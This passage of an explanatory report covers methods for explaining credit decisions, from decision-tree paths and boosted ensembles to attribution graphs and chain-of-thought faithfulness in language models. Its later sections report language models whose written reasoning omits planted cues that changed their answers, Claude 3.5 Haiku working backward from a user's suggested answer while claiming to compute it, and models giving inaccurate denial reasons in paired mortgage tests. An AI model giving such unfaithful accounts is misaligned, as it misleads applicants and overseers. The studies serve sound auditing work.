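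Programs that search for the best small tree also produce paths with needless inputs. In published examples from two of them, OSDT and GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of the paths had such inputs. Izza and colleagues also prove that for some rules, every possible tree has such a path. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of ten marks. A tree has to test the marks in some order, so an applicant whose only mark comes last gets a path of ten tests, although that mark alone is enough for a refusal. The small model's rule has the same difficulty. Once utilisation is high, either of two marks leads to refusal, so every tree that makes the model's eight decisions has at least one path with a needless test.

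Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if that means having short explanations. But the needless inputs can be removed quickly, in an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI, so a lender that uses a single tree has little excuse for copying its reasons from an unshortened path.

### What a sufficient reason leaves out

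Shortening the path would not help Applicant A. In the first tree, A's path contains only utilisation and file age, and both are needed to guarantee the refusal. But if A waited until the file was no longer young, the bank would still refuse the loan because of the delinquency, which is not on the path. Izza and colleagues look only for reasons within the path, on the grounds that others reveal little about why the tree took that route. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs the other reasons too.

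Every reason can be listed when there are three inputs, but *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) notes that this is usually infeasible with many, and that two sufficient reasons for the same decision can differ on many inputs. It proposes summarising the reasons by the inputs that appear in all of them and those that appear in at least one, which a computer can find quickly for a single tree. For Applicant A, utilisation appears in both reasons, while delinquency and file age appear in one each. This summary puts utilisation first without averaging over orders, but it no longer shows that either of the other two marks would be enough alongside utilisation.

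A sufficient reason can also be long, because it has to hold for every possible record, including very unlikely ones. Some researchers therefore accept a set of inputs that preserves the decision with a chosen probability. If the other two marks occur independently and each is present half the time, high utilisation alone preserves Applicant A's refusal in 75% of cases. The figure is 52% if 40% of people have young files and, independently, 20% have recent delinquencies. The explanation then depends on the choice of population, much as a Shapley value does. Explanations of this kind are also harder to compute. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that no fast method can find the smallest such sets for all trees unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) nevertheless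 reports that practical algorithms shortened the explanations for large trees in return for a small, known loss of certainty.

Sufficient reasons also don't show how high a default risk the model predicts, a limitation that *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) sets out to address for boosted trees. High utilisation and a delinquency guarantee that the bank will refuse Applicant A, but with only those two facts fixed, the predicted default probability could be 23% or 50%. The difference would matter to a lender that also uses the score to set interest rates.

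### Why an ensemble has no single path

In the boosted version of the small model, Applicant A's record follows one path in each of the two trees, and these paths add 0.8 and 2.2 to the starting value of −3. The refusal comes only from comparing the total of 0 with the cutoff, so neither path ends in a refusal. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (Luzio, 2026) uses models with 300 trees up to four levels deep, so each record follows 300 paths with up to 1,200 tests in total. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) dismisses reporting the decision path as unhelpful for ensembles of many trees.

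One can turn an ensemble into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to each end point of the first, then a copy of the third to each end point of the result, and so on. A tree four levels deep has up to 16 end points, so combining 300 of them could produce 16³⁰⁰ end points, a number with 362 digits. Many branches would contain contradictory tests and could be cut. But *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023) proves that for some datasets, any single tree that classifies the data in the same way as the smallest ensemble is exponentially larger, so cutting cannot always make the tree small.

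In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer look for the smallest tree that makes the same decision as an ensemble for every possible record. They first divide the space of records into cells at every threshold the trees use. The decision never changes within a cell, so their program only has to find the shortest series of tests that separates cells with different decisions. The small model has eight cells, but ten inputs with 50 thresholds each would produce about 10¹⁷. Even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast in all cases. Vidal and colleagues could still find the optimal tree for many datasets of practical interest. Such a tree gives each applicant a single path to the ensemble's decision. However, it does not reproduce the ensemble's score, and its paths can contain needless tests, as any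 tree's can.

Sufficient reasons carry over to ensembles more easily because they depend only on a model's decisions, not on how it is built. Checking that U with D is sufficient in the two boosted trees means finding the lowest total they can produce when both marks are present. The delinquency tree adds 0.8 and the other adds at least 1.0, so the score is at least −1.2, which is above the cutoff of −1.5. In a large ensemble, adding up each tree's lowest value can give too low a total, because two trees may reach their minimums only at contradictory values of the same input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes how researchers handle this for random forests and boosted trees with general-purpose logic and optimisation solvers. Finding one sufficient reason takes about one sufficiency check per input, although each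 check can be slow.

### Substitutes for a path

Many tools produce something that looks like a path or a set of reasons without solving these harder problems. For example, path-based methods such as Saabas credit each test with the change it makes in the average output. These contributions are quick to compute and add up to the right total, but unlike TreeSHAP's values they reflect only one order of the inputs. In the invented training set of 100 people, the tree for utilisation and file age has an average output of 0.52. The average is 1.30 among people with high utilisation, and the output for Applicant A is 2.20. If the tree tests utilisation first, utilisation gets 0.78 and file age gets 0.90. If it tests file age first, utilisation gets 1.65 and file age gets 0.03.

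Luzio instead uses the paths to compare a declined applicant with an accepted one. In every tree where both reach the same end point, the difference is zero. In the other trees, Luzio subtracts one output from the other and attributes the result to the input where the two paths first split. In an example from the FICO home equity data, the declined applicant had used 81% of their revolving credit and the accepted applicant had used none. This input accounted for 2.260 of the 2.734 gap in log odds, spread over 75 trees. The contributions added up to the whole gap, so an auditor could check the arithmetic without access to the model.

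The arithmetic is exact, but the division among inputs can mislead. Changing only the declined applicant's revolving credit to match the accepted applicant's would have moved the score by 1.110, less than half the contribution listed for revolving credit. The small model shows how this can happen. When Luzio's method compares Applicant A with the clean record, the two paths in the second tree split at utilisation, so utilisation gets the whole 2.2 and the young file gets nothing. If the tree tested file age first, the young file would get the whole 2.2. Luzio acknowledges that nobody has shown that compliance staff benefit from these audit trails.

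Extracted rules show inputs that act together in the same rule. Each path in a tree is a rule, such as "if utilisation is high and the file is young, add 2.2". An ensemble of 300 trees with 16 end points each contains 4,800 such rules, so a program has to select or merge them. According to Vidal and colleagues, Friedman and Popescu did this in 2008 by fitting a linear model to rules from the trees. A short list of rules is readable, but it generally doesn't produce the same scores as the ensemble.

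A surrogate tree is a tree trained to imitate another model's outputs. Vidal and Ferry trace the approach back to TREPAN, a 1995 method for extracting trees from neural networks. Most surrogates have to agree with the original model only on a finite set of records, and a high rate of agreement can hide serious gaps. Suppose a surrogate for the small model declines everyone who has both high utilisation and a young file, and nobody else. If one in five people in each group of the training set has a recent delinquency, the surrogate agrees with the model for 94 of the 100 people. But the surrogate approves six of the 16 people the model declines, so it can't explain those six refusals. Vidal and Ferry note that one can instead require exact agreement within a limited region, such as the records that are plausible in practice.

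Ribeiro and colleagues proposed anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule meant to keep the decision for one applicant the same when other details in the record change. Vidal and Ferry describe anchors as approximations of sufficient reasons. A program tests candidate rules on altered copies of the applicant's record and looks for one under which the model almost always gives the same decision. This works without access to the model's internals, but the sample may miss rare exceptions. If nearly everyone with high utilisation also had a young file or a delinquency, high utilisation alone might pass as an anchor for Applicant A, even though the bank approves the few people with high utilisation who have neither.

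### Tracing a whole lending system

All these methods assume that one model made the decision. A lender may instead apply knockout rules, which automatically decline applications that fail a fixed condition, then run one or more models, then let staff override the result. Suppose the bank declines anyone with an open bankruptcy before running the small model, and Applicant A has one. The bankruptcy rule ended the process, so Shapley values for A's score would explain a calculation that played no part in the refusal. Yet resolving the bankruptcy would not get A the loan, because the model would then reject the application. The order of the stages hides reasons, just as the order of tests does in a tree.

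Staff overrides can add reasons that no model contains. An applicant whose only mark is high utilisation scores −2.0 and passes. If a loan officer then declines the application because the applicant's job is unstable, an explanation of the model would list reasons for a refusal the model did not recommend.

*Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement between the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and the student loan company Earnest Operations, describes a real system of this kind. The office announced the settlement in July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. Earnest paid $2.5 million but denied the allegations and admitted no violation of the law.

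According to the state, Earnest's automated process generally had three stages, called prescreen decline, quick decline and risk score. Earnest used different models at different times, and the first two stages included knockout rules. Until June 2023, one of these rules automatically declined applicants without at least a green card, before they submitted a full application. The models' scores led to recommendations on whether to approve a loan and at what interest rate.

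Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or credit committee to approve exceptions to those recommendations, but the state alleged that, until 2018, underwriters overrode the recommendations at their own discretion, with no written policy on how to decide and no practice of recording what they did. A single manual adjustment could move an application across the approval threshold. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes.

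The state also alleged that some of the reasons in Earnest's notices were wrong. Employees who declined an application chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Versions of this menu left out educational inputs that the models used, such as school rank and degree type. When the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically, but this model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason. An employee then had to determine why the lending model had declined the application, without any insight into how it had reached that result.

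The settlement requires Earnest to keep records that would let someone retrace its decisions:

- For each application, the inputs, the model's predictions, how Earnest used them, the decision and any price offered, along with the later repayment history if it made the loan.
- For each model, the training algorithm, the training and test data, the parameters, the dates of use and the results of tests for unlawful discrimination.
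- For each knockout rule, the inputs and thresholds, the dates of use and the results of the same kind of tests.
- For each decision that involved staff judgement, documentation of that decision.

Earnest must keep documentation of automated and staff decisions for at least four years after acting on an application. It must also have a way to check that every reason in every notice is accurate, which would rule out a menu that forces staff to choose a substitute reason.

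The dates are easy to overlook, but without them nobody can tell which version of a model or rule the lender applied. A lender that wants to reproduce its explanations as well as its decisions also needs to record which rule or person ended the process, which version of the reason generator ran, and, if it uses Shapley values, which reference records it used. An employee investigating an unexplained refusal could then rerun the right model on the stored inputs and change them, one at a time and in combination, to see which changes reverse the decision.

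## Can the steps inside a neural network or language model be traced?

A bank that runs its own neural network can store every number the network computes for a refused applicant, and rerunning the network on the same inputs will reproduce the refusal. This record is as complete as the path through a decision tree. But each step in a tree tests a named input, while nobody knows what most of a network's intermediate numbers mean.

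The small credit model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network computes its score and, halfway through, has to carry two facts forward: whether the applicant has a recent delinquency (D), and whether high utilisation coincides with a young file (U × Y). It could store them as separate values. But training only makes the scores accurate, so the network could equally well store

p = UY + D

q = UY − D

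and finish with

score = −3 + 1.0U + 1.0p + 0.2q

All eight kinds of applicant get the same scores as before. For Applicant A, p is 2 and q is 0, so a log of the calculation would record that p added 2.0 to the score and q added nothing. Both entries are correct, but neither is a reason for refusing a loan. A reader can recover the reasons only by knowing that half the sum of p and q is the interaction and half their difference is the delinquency.

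In a real network, nobody knows in advance which combinations to look for. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that a single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated concepts, perhaps because the model has to represent more concepts than it has units. They did this work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models.

### Internal features and interventions

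An internal feature is a pattern in a network's intermediate values that corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as half the sum of p and q. Statisticians also call a model's inputs features, but those are already known. Researchers often look for internal features by training a second network to rebuild the first one's values from a large set of patterns, only a few of which may be active at a time. They then label a pattern by reading the texts that activate it.

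The label is a guess, and a feature that always appears with delinquency may not affect the score. Researchers check by intervention, changing the feature partway through the calculation and letting the rest run as usual. If we switch off the interaction for Applicant A but leave the delinquency unchanged, p falls from 2 to 1 and q from 0 to −1. The score drops to −1.2, the same as for an applicant with an older file. Setting p to zero would lower the score by 2.0, because that also removes the delinquency. Integrated gradients would divide the score among the three inputs without showing any of these steps.

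### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues designed their method for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token.

The researchers begin by training a more readable replacement for the MLPs, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer l, it turns the network's internal values x into features a. It then uses the features from that layer and all earlier ones to imitate the MLP's output y:

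a(l) = JumpReLU( E(l) x(l) )

ŷ(l) = Σ W(k→l) a(k), summed over layers k from 1 to l

E and W are tables of weights, and JumpReLU passes a value on if it is above a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Training reduces the sum of the squared difference between ŷ and y and a penalty on active features, which keeps most features at zero. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

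The replacement is a rough copy of the original model. Its normalised reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

They therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. At each layer and token, they add an error term that supplies whatever the transcoder missed. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and hold them fixed. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but only for that prompt, because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the error terms are specific to the input. Since the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two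 models work in the same way.

The graph has nodes for the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. An arrow from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is its direct effect on the target per unit of activation. Because the attention patterns are fixed, these effects add up. The arrows into a feature sum to the value that has to exceed its threshold. The arithmetic at each node is therefore that of a scorecard.

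A graph for Applicant A might contain a feature labelled "heavy borrowing on a new file", with a threshold of 1.5 and arrows of 1 each from utilisation and the young file. Together, the arrows give the feature an activation of 2, which is multiplied by a weight of 0.6 to add 1.2 to the score. Direct arrows from utilisation and delinquency add 1.0 and 0.8. Shapley values would give the young file 0.6, but the graph shows that the young file affects the score only through a feature that also needs high utilisation.

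Real graphs are far larger and can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths, then remove the weakest nodes. This pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and cuts the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained. A person then groups nodes with similar roles and labels each group.

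The graph describes the replacement model, so each mechanism in it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test one, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. When the researchers made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

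### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and this group together promoted "Austin".

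When the researchers then suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku itself, the Texas features weakened, the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they ran the original prompt and replaced the Texas features with these, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because neither state appears in the prompt and the graph predicted how the answer would change.

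A model's steps can differ from those a person would take. Ameisen and colleagues found that when Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features works on the final digits while others estimate the size of the sum, and the results combine to give 95. When they suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the units column. Suppressing the final 9 should then have given 92, as if Haiku had added 6 to 6, but it gave 91. If a language model added up an applicant's debts this way, an accurate trace would not look like any calculation in the bank's procedures.

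### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model did. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through features. The rest passed through error terms, which have no arrows leading into them and no interpretation. On a prompt with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms.

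Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model picks which parts of its input to use. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and gave it three options, of which 1945 was (B). The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but did not show how Haiku had picked out that option, because this depended on attention. A language model that reads a credit record as text also has to pick out the lines that matter, so a graph could show that a refusal drew on the line about missed payments without showing why the model relied on that line more than the others.

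The graphs also normally include only active features. In Haiku, features for a familiar name suppress the features that make it reply that it can't answer. Explaining why it answers therefore requires knowing about some of the millions of features that stayed off. For a loan, the graph might leave out a feature for steady repayment that would have led to approval if it had activated.

Labels are another source of error. The researchers looked for a feature that promotes the word "during", using twelve prompts that Haiku completes with that word. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, so a person has to decide which features to group as one concept.

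### Extensions to other models

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method, according to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a version of Google's Gemma that handles images as well as text, and still relies on human experts to derive the final diagram from the graph.

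*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to FLUX.1, an image generator. To test the graphs, it removes single features from the original network and compares the effects with the graphs' predictions. It reports that a simpler transcoder, with a separate part for each layer, was about as accurate as Ameisen and colleagues' version had been in a similar test on a language model. It tested the graphs of 86 features, which came from its own case studies and are not a random sample.

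Nobody appears to have published an attribution graph of a bank's production credit model. Building one requires access to the network's weights, which a lender that rents a language model over the internet generally doesn't have. The method also doesn't work on scorecards or boosted trees, because they have no MLP layers to replace.

### Does written reasoning show how a model decided?

A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. For a loan application, the text might cover the applicant's income, card balances and missed payments and end with a refusal. The text is itself an output of the network, so although it looks like a decision path that anyone can read, it may leave out something that changed the decision.

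Researchers plant cues in questions to test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 language models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with one pointing to a wrong option. If a model changed its answer to that option, Young concluded that the cue had influenced it. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning openly relied on the cue.

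A lender could run the same test on an applicant whose only weakness is high credit utilisation. It would add a sentence to the record saying that a senior underwriter thinks the bank should decline. If the added sentence changed the model's decision from approval to refusal, but its stated reasoning covered only the card balances, the reasoning left out the cause of the change.

In Young's experiment, the answer followed the cue in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning openly relied on the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate varied by cue and by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but depended little on model size.

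| What the cue told the model | Cases | Reasoning openly relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

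The two cues with the lowest rates have counterparts in lending, where a loan file may well contain a colleague's opinion or an earlier decision on the same applicant.

These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models, gave 82.6% for the same cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3% and 98.9%. An earlier Anthropic study, whose design Young adapted, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the cues were more explicit, the criteria were broader, or the model had since changed.

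Which text one reads also matters, because the models in this experiment produced a long working text followed by a short answer for the user. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the working texts mentioned the cue, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers, so a loan officer who saw only the final answers would have missed most of the cues. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0% of the working texts and none of the final answers mentioned the cue.

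Whether a model's reasoning discloses a cue also depends on where the cue appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) put identical cues either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. In 12 of 15 models, the reasoning disclosed an implicit cue from the user more often than an explicit one from a tool. A lending system that fetches credit reports through software would receive much of its information from tool output.

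### When the reasoning has to be written down

*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) concludes that unfaithful reasoning is a systematic problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. A written account of a large calculation has to omit something, and an omission doesn't make the rest false. This is a fair point about the planted-cue test, which checks whether the account mentions one particular fact. But it is less reassuring to an applicant if the omitted fact changed the decision.

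METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggests when written reasoning is likely to be informative. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, observed that the usual clues are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down, so its researchers made harder ones. In one example, a note about a change to some computer code gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were mathematics problems that the models could not solve without the clue, so a correct answer meant that they had used it.

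METR then looked at clues that the models could almost never work out without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs, it found only three in which the written reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. Even with complex clues, the models often failed a stricter test that required them to say they were using the clue. METR had written its prompts to make the models use the clues more reliably than they normally would. The result therefore supports reading the text for the steps of a long calculation, but not relying on it to disclose every influence.

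A language model can probably apply the rule "decline if U and (Y or D)" without writing out its steps, so it could refuse Applicant A for one reason and write down another. It is more likely to need written steps to estimate an applicant's monthly debt payments from a year of bank statements. A mistake in that calculation, such as counting a transfer as income, would then have a good chance of appearing in the text.

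Researchers can use attribution graphs to check a model's written reasoning against its internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out a final answer of 4. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The graph showed that Haiku got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku changed its written working to fit them. In a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

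The researchers knew what they were looking for in these examples, which makes the task easier than an audit. Two later papers try to make such checks more systematic. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each written step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) looks for differences between the internal graphs and the text.

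### The reasons language models give for credit decisions

A few studies have compared what language models write about credit decisions with what affects their outputs. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, gave LendingClub loan records to three small language models and asked each for the probability of repayment. They computed Shapley values for 250 of the loans and separately asked the models whether each input would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. In all three models' answers, a high debt-to-income ratio counted against repayment. But for Google's Gemma-2-9B, high ratios had positive Shapley values, meaning they raised the predicted probability of repayment.

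*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), by the same researchers, extended the comparison to company bankruptcies and the renewal of financial licences, using four small models. The researchers classified an input's measured effect as positive if the correlation between the input's values and its Shapley values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. When the models also had to give a brief explanation, their answers matched the measured effects for between 29% and 57% of inputs, averaged over the three datasets, compared with 33% for guessing. On the loan data, Gemma-2-9B was right about 8 of 12 inputs and Qwen-2.5-7B about 3. The researchers suspect that the models' answers reflect the words in an input's name more than its effect on their predictions.

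This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers asked about each input in general, not about a particular applicant, and a single direction can't describe an effect that depends on another input, as the young file's effect depends on utilisation. They also estimated each set of Shapley values from only four orders and five reference points. Some of the disagreement may come from those choices.

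Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested four small language models on pairs of mortgage applications instead of using attributions. Each of the 8,373 pairs contained a real US application from a neighbourhood with a large minority population and an altered copy. The copy kept the same income, loan amount, debt ratio and loan-to-value ratio, but replaced the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly White area with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The models had to approve or deny each application and, if they denied it, choose from the nine reasons that US lenders use in their mortgage reports.

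Three of the four models denied the minority-area versions more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B and Hispanic areas in New York. The stated reasons changed too, even when a model denied both versions. These are some of the larger differences among those pairs.

| Stated reason | Model | Areas | Minority version | White version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Llama-3.1-8B | Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
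| Credit history | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Black, Georgia | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Insufficient cash | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Hispanic, New York | 35.3% | 18.0% |
| Incomplete application | Qwen2.5-7B | Black, Illinois | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| Other | Mistral-7B | Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The credit-history row is the clearest failure. The prompts contained no credit history, so no choice of reference or value function could make credit history an accurate reason. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the official commentary on US notices requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered". The rise in "Other" is harder to interpret because the list had no code for the neighbourhood. If a model's decision depended on the neighbourhood, none of the specific reasons listed would have been accurate.

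Agarwal and colleagues also told the models to ignore the neighbourhood. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the average gap in denials from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points. But the model then cited credit history more often for the minority version in 10 of the 15 combinations of state and group, a difference it had not shown before. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap widened slightly.

All four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not use the prompt format each was trained on. The prompts also lacked credit scores and other facts an underwriter would normally have, which may have increased the influence of the neighbourhood. A lender can't assume that a larger model with a full application would behave the same way, but it could run the same paired test on its own system without access to the model's internals.

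If a lender uses a language model only to put another model's attributions into words, the explanation is easier to check, because the lender can compare each sentence with the numbers it supplied. The lender still has to make that comparison. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that an explanation with no basis in those numbers can be more persuasive than the correct one, because it is just as fluent.

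## How can one tell whether an explanation is right?

Anyone can check an explanation of the small credit model against its formula, but 300 boosted trees or a neural network are too complex to check by eye. Data scientists therefore often run several explanation tools on such models and compare the results, which frequently disagree.

### Explanations that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, 21 of whom had often seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. These data scientists compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the sizes of the numbers from different tools were not directly comparable.

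The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on models for four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with seven inputs. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods placed the same word in fewer than 10% of the top 11 positions. But on photographs divided into regions, the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP had an average correlation of 0.90.

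In a separate survey, 14 people said they had met such conflicts at work. Seven resolved them with personal rules, such as using a favourite method. Five had no way to resolve them, and two measured how well each explanation matched the model.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an input, while a Shapley value divides the whole difference between the model's output and a reference output among the inputs. For Applicant A, LIME gave the young file 0.8 in one setting and the Shapley value was 0.6, and both calculations were correct.

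A single method can also give different explanations of the same prediction, which is harder to excuse than disagreement between methods. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each prediction, keeping the model fixed and drawing a new sample of 100 reference records each time. With an FT-Transformer, a type of neural network, on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top-ranked input differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. Picking more representative samples lowered this to 32.0%. Results on the German Credit dataset were much more stable, and the usual top input ranked first in about 96% of runs.

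The contributions barely changed between runs, but several inputs had contributions of almost the same size, so small shifts changed their order. A lender that sent applicants only the top reasons could therefore send a different letter after another run, even though the numbers would differ little. On Give Me Some Credit, the rankings for several kinds of model varied more when the prediction was confident, with a probability close to 0 or 1, than when the probability was near 50%.

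Replacing the sample with 100 summary records, chosen by a clustering program, made the runs agree much more closely with one another. But the summary records provided a slightly different basis for comparison than the full training data. For 78% to 90% of these explanations, the top three inputs differed from those obtained with the full data by more than the researchers' benchmark for random reshuffling. A bank with a tree-based model can avoid the sampling because programs such as WOODELF can use millions of reference records.

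### Two accurate models, two explanations

A bank usually tries several models before choosing one, and the choice can affect the reasons it gives for a decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, three times each. It then compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of models, using only the records on which all five made the same yes/no prediction, about 68% of the total. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

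In a test on 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of pairs disagreed on at least one of the top three inputs, which are the ones people look at.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, which trees can represent and a linear model can't. To rule out chance differences in training, Thackshanaramana also trained XGBoost twice on identical data with different random seeds. The two rankings always matched perfectly, while those from XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37. The perfect match is weak evidence, though, because XGBoost does no random sampling under its default settings, so the two runs may have produced the same model. The main study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the regression, which may account for some of the gap. And the models agreed only on the predicted class, so they could still have given the same person quite different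 probabilities.

The small credit model shows that the effect is real even so. Consider a scorecard without any interaction:

score = −3 + 1.0U + 0.8D + 0.6Y

With the same cutoff of −1.5, the scorecard makes the same decision as the small model for all eight kinds of applicant. But when the bank compares Applicant A with an approved applicant who has high utilisation only, the scorecard's reasons are delinquency (0.8), then file age (0.6), while the small model's are file age (1.2), then delinquency (0.8). Each list is correct for its own model, so the difference doesn't mean either is wrong. But a bank can't explain a refusal by its boosted model with the reasons from a simpler model, even if both reach the same decisions.

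### Testing an explanation against the model

Agreement between explanations is weak evidence that they are right, so researchers test each one for faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues define this as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. In most tests, researchers change some of the inputs, run the model again, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

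Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests the numbers in an attribution:

infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

Here s is the model's score, x is the applicant's record and I is a change to it. φ·I is the fall in the score that the attribution predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. A lower value is better.

Switching off Applicant A's marks one at a time lowers the score by 2.2 for utilisation, 0.8 for delinquency and 1.2 for the young file. The Shapley values of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.6 are too low by 0.6 for utilisation and the young file, so the infidelity is (0.36 + 0 + 0.36)/3 = 0.24. An explanation that used 2.2, 0.8 and 1.2 would have an infidelity of zero, even though they add up to 4.2 and there are only 3.0 points to explain.

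The test can also switch off marks in pairs and all three together, which makes seven possible changes. Over these seven, the infidelity is 0.21 for the Shapley values and 0.41 for the one-at-a-time numbers, because adding the one-at-a-time numbers counts the interaction twice whenever utilisation and the young file are switched off together. This reverses the ranking from the test that switched off only single marks, where the one-at-a-time numbers were the better explanation.

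Two other common tests apply to a selected set of inputs, called a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues introduced them in 2020 for text, where a rationale is a set of words:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the rationale kept)

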